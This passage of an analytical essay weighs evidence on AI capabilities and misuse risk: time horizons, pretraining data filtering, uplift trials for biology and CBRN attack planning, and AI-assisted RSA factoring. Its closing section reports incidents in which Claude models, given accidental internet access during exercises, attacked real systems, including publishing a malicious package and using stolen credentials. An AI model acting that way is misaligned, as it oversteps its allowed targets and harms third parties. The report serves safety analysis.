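A defender of the original argument would do better to set aside whether abilities are new and argue that models can combine only so much, which limits what they can do by themselves. The existential threat Tayyar Madabushi had in mind was a model doing something dangerous on its own, so a limit on unaided work would count against it.

There is good evidence that even the strongest models have this limit. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They do well at checking training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks related to running models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had described a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of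 up to a few days under human direction, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Models do worst at work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this if models struggle to combine skills in areas where they have had little practice with feedback.

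Present models are bad at choosing goals, picking promising ideas and noticing when something has gone wrong. This is the strongest reason to think that they are less dangerous than their best performances suggest, but it applies mainly to models working alone. A person can do these things for the model, so the limit is much less reassuring when the user already knows a dangerous field and wants an assistant.

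The limit also moves quickly. METR measures it with the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already looked much too conservative, because a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

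These figures are also harder to compare than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who relies on a model's limits for safety has to measure them again for every new model, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

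## Evidence from biology and computer security

If a model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training data, a developer can try to remove the documents that supply it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the text they had collected and others on the same text without documents related to the misuse of biology.

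### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining collection. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

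O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them probably knows hazardous things too. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four options, a flaw of the Clever Hans kind. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

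The effect also lasted. The filtered models resisted learning the subject even when the researchers trained them for 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner, and one wore off even when the extra training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles. This makes sense if suppression only hides what a model has learned, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

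But the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, so anyone who could supply the facts could restore the performance. One of the suppression methods made models worse at using such passages, and it worked well combined with filtering. No defence held up when models were both trained further and given a passage.

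These models are small by current standards, and the test covers facts, not the skill of planning or carrying out an experiment. Filtering is likely to work less well on skills, because a model can learn to troubleshoot or plan from documents on almost any subject.

### Inferring what was left out

A model may also infer a missing fact from the rest of its training data. Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one of their five tasks, they trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, although no training document gave the city's name. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on these tasks. Training sometimes worked even when a model could not find the pattern from the same examples in its prompt.

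This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning. One possible reason is that Treutlein's models saw many hints about the same hidden fact, whereas a model combining two facts needs both of them.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training to explain new examples. It also cites a finding that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show, even though their training included no description of it.

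None of this involved hazardous biology, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently did not reconstruct much of the knowledge filtered out of their training data. However, O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much, so they probably removed many of the hints as well. A stronger model might need fewer hints, and a developer could not remove them all without also removing much ordinary biology.

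Tracing an ability to training therefore gives developers a means of control, but mainly over knowledge that is found in a limited set of documents and that users cannot easily supply. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its own model could filter the training data, then give trusted users access to a database of the removed material. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot control what users give the model to read.

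Developers of specialised biology software sometimes publish only part of the method, but withholding the rest may also fail as a safeguard. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute described a test of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*). If they can, restricting access to the original tool will offer less protection.

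### Whether it is all on the internet

People who doubt that models are dangerous often say that all the information a model can give about weapons is already on the internet. Although this sounds like a claim about novelty, it is reassuring only if it means that models give little uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with their other resources. A model could save someone a year of reading without producing any new information, and a new discovery may give no uplift to a person who cannot use it.

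The claim would be well supported by a trial in which people with only a search engine did about as well as people who also had a current model. The participants would have to resemble the people we are worried about, and there would have to be enough of them to detect a difference that matters.

An early RAND Corporation trial, published in 2024, appeared to support the claim. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). But a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a real difference, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

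More recent trials have had conflicting results, largely because they measure different things. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), even though the information may all have been online.

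The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the result less impressive. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices did not know when to trust the model or how to use it well.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them access to the leading models of the time, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet.

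That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. The people with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

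### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the poor laboratory results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Participants' ratings in Hong's trial seem to support this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

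Later evidence has weakened this explanation somewhat. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having got this step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. The others often didn't because the model had given them bad advice. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate was about 41 per cent among those with a workable plan, compared with 21 per cent among all 56.

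The people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41 per cent is an upper estimate. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to find out whether they help more.

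Hong's trial used standard procedures and Zhang's study also involved known components, so their use does not explain why the uplift was small in Hong's laboratory trial and large in Zhang's study. The uplift was small in the trial because the models made mistakes and the work required practised manual skill, neither of which depends on whether the information was new.

### Good instructions without much uplift

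Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest of the recent trials, with 527 non-experts and a model the company had not yet released. Each participant wrote a plan for an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

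The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as material if the model produced a statistically significant gain of at least 10 per cent of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and biology showed the least uplift. Yet in every area experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert teacher's for some of the plans, from 19 per cent in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry.

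In the biology study, the model gave some expert-level help, yet people with a search engine wrote comparable plans. This is some of the best support for the claim that the information is all on the internet, and a reason not to judge danger from a model's answers alone. But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. The threshold was also strict, since a model that greatly helped people start a plan but not revise one would not have met it.

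Amazon then added training against the radiological problem and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold on a second test. Developers can evidently reduce uplift without first identifying the documents it came from.

Smaller trials deserve less weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. The developers concluded that neither gave novices material uplift, although the result was not statistically significant and one participant was a marked outlier. Comparing two models can show whether releasing the new one increases the risk, but not how much either helps novices beyond what a search engine offers.

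The results of any such trial depend on who takes part, for how long, and on which tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that people often base decisions on the results without knowing where a trial's assumptions stop holding. Most of the trials used novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect of having a model, but almost all their participants had very little experience.

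O'Brien and colleagues also rely on a version of the internet claim when they say that giving a filtered model a search tool probably adds limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. Zhang's results give some reason to doubt this, since people who could only search did much worse than those who also had a model. But Zhang's models already contained a great deal of biological knowledge. A fair test would compare people who have a search engine with people who also have a filtered model that can search.

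### Two factoring records from existing software

In a computer security case from September 2026, we know where nearly all the components came from. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but working backwards becomes extremely hard when the number has hundreds of digits. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

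Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on September 3, as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. Lu works at the AI company Cognition and had help from AI agents, according to kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, as Weis (2026) describes in *RSA-896*.

Neither record needed new mathematics. Claude helped Weis adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

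Because the method is known, we can estimate what else it could do. For a number N, the running time of the general number field sieve grows roughly in proportion to

exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

Taking Weis's 30 GPU-years as the starting point gives these estimates:

| Size of number | Difficulty compared with 896 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 862 bits | 0.39 | 12 |
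| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

The formula ignores practical limits such as memory, so the figures are rough. Still, an organisation with 10,000 suitable GPUs could do 900 GPU-years of work in about a month. This is consistent with Weis's warning, which Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs.

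The records threaten people who still use 1,024-bit keys as much as they would if the components were new. But the familiar components do explain why 2,048-bit keys, the current standard, remain out of reach unless someone finds a better method. Explaining the records by known parts should reassure us about these longer keys, because we know how much more computation the method needs as keys get longer, and not merely that the method is old.

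We know much less about how much the AI agents contributed, because nobody ran the same projects without them. The software was already public, yet the record had stood for six years, so adapting the software may have been difficult. The record may also have stood because few people with a thousand idle GPUs had wanted to try.

The factoring records and the biology trials also involved very different users. Lu and Weis could run a large computing project, and anyone can check a factorization with a single multiplication. The novices in the laboratory often could not tell whether the model's advice was right until an experiment failed. A trial with novices may therefore be weak evidence of how much a model helps a specialist whose results are easy to check.

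### Models that broke into real systems

A person chose the goal in each of these cases. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked systems nobody had meant them to attack. An outside company had built security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

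In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Security specialists have known about this kind of attack for years.

Anthropic found two main faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It had seen milder forms of both before, for example when a model in a business simulation justified fixing prices. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, but they changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults could be. The behaviour did more damage this time because the model was more capable and was connected to the internet.

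Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To see whether this explained its actions, Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was not allowed, the model went ahead much less often.

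Anthropic knew about both faults in advance, but that was not enough to predict the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. Testing for each fault alone was not enough, just as testing a pigeon separately on pushing and climbing would not show whether it could reach the banana.

Training gave Anthropic some control over the behaviour, though less precisely than filtering controls facts. Anthropic could not find a single source of the biased reasoning in the training data, but adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a separate test. In a simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models always correctly wrote before acting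 that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

Isolating the exercises from the internet, as intended, would have been more dependable. Anthropic believes it would have prevented all of the incidents. That agrees with the evidence from biology and factoring, where the effect was smaller when something necessary was missing, such as a fact, correct advice, hands-on skill or enough computing power. The effect was not smaller in any of these cases just because the parts were familiar.

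The incidents are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. A search of about 481 million other transcripts found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts probably did not combine an instruction to attack with an open connection. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.
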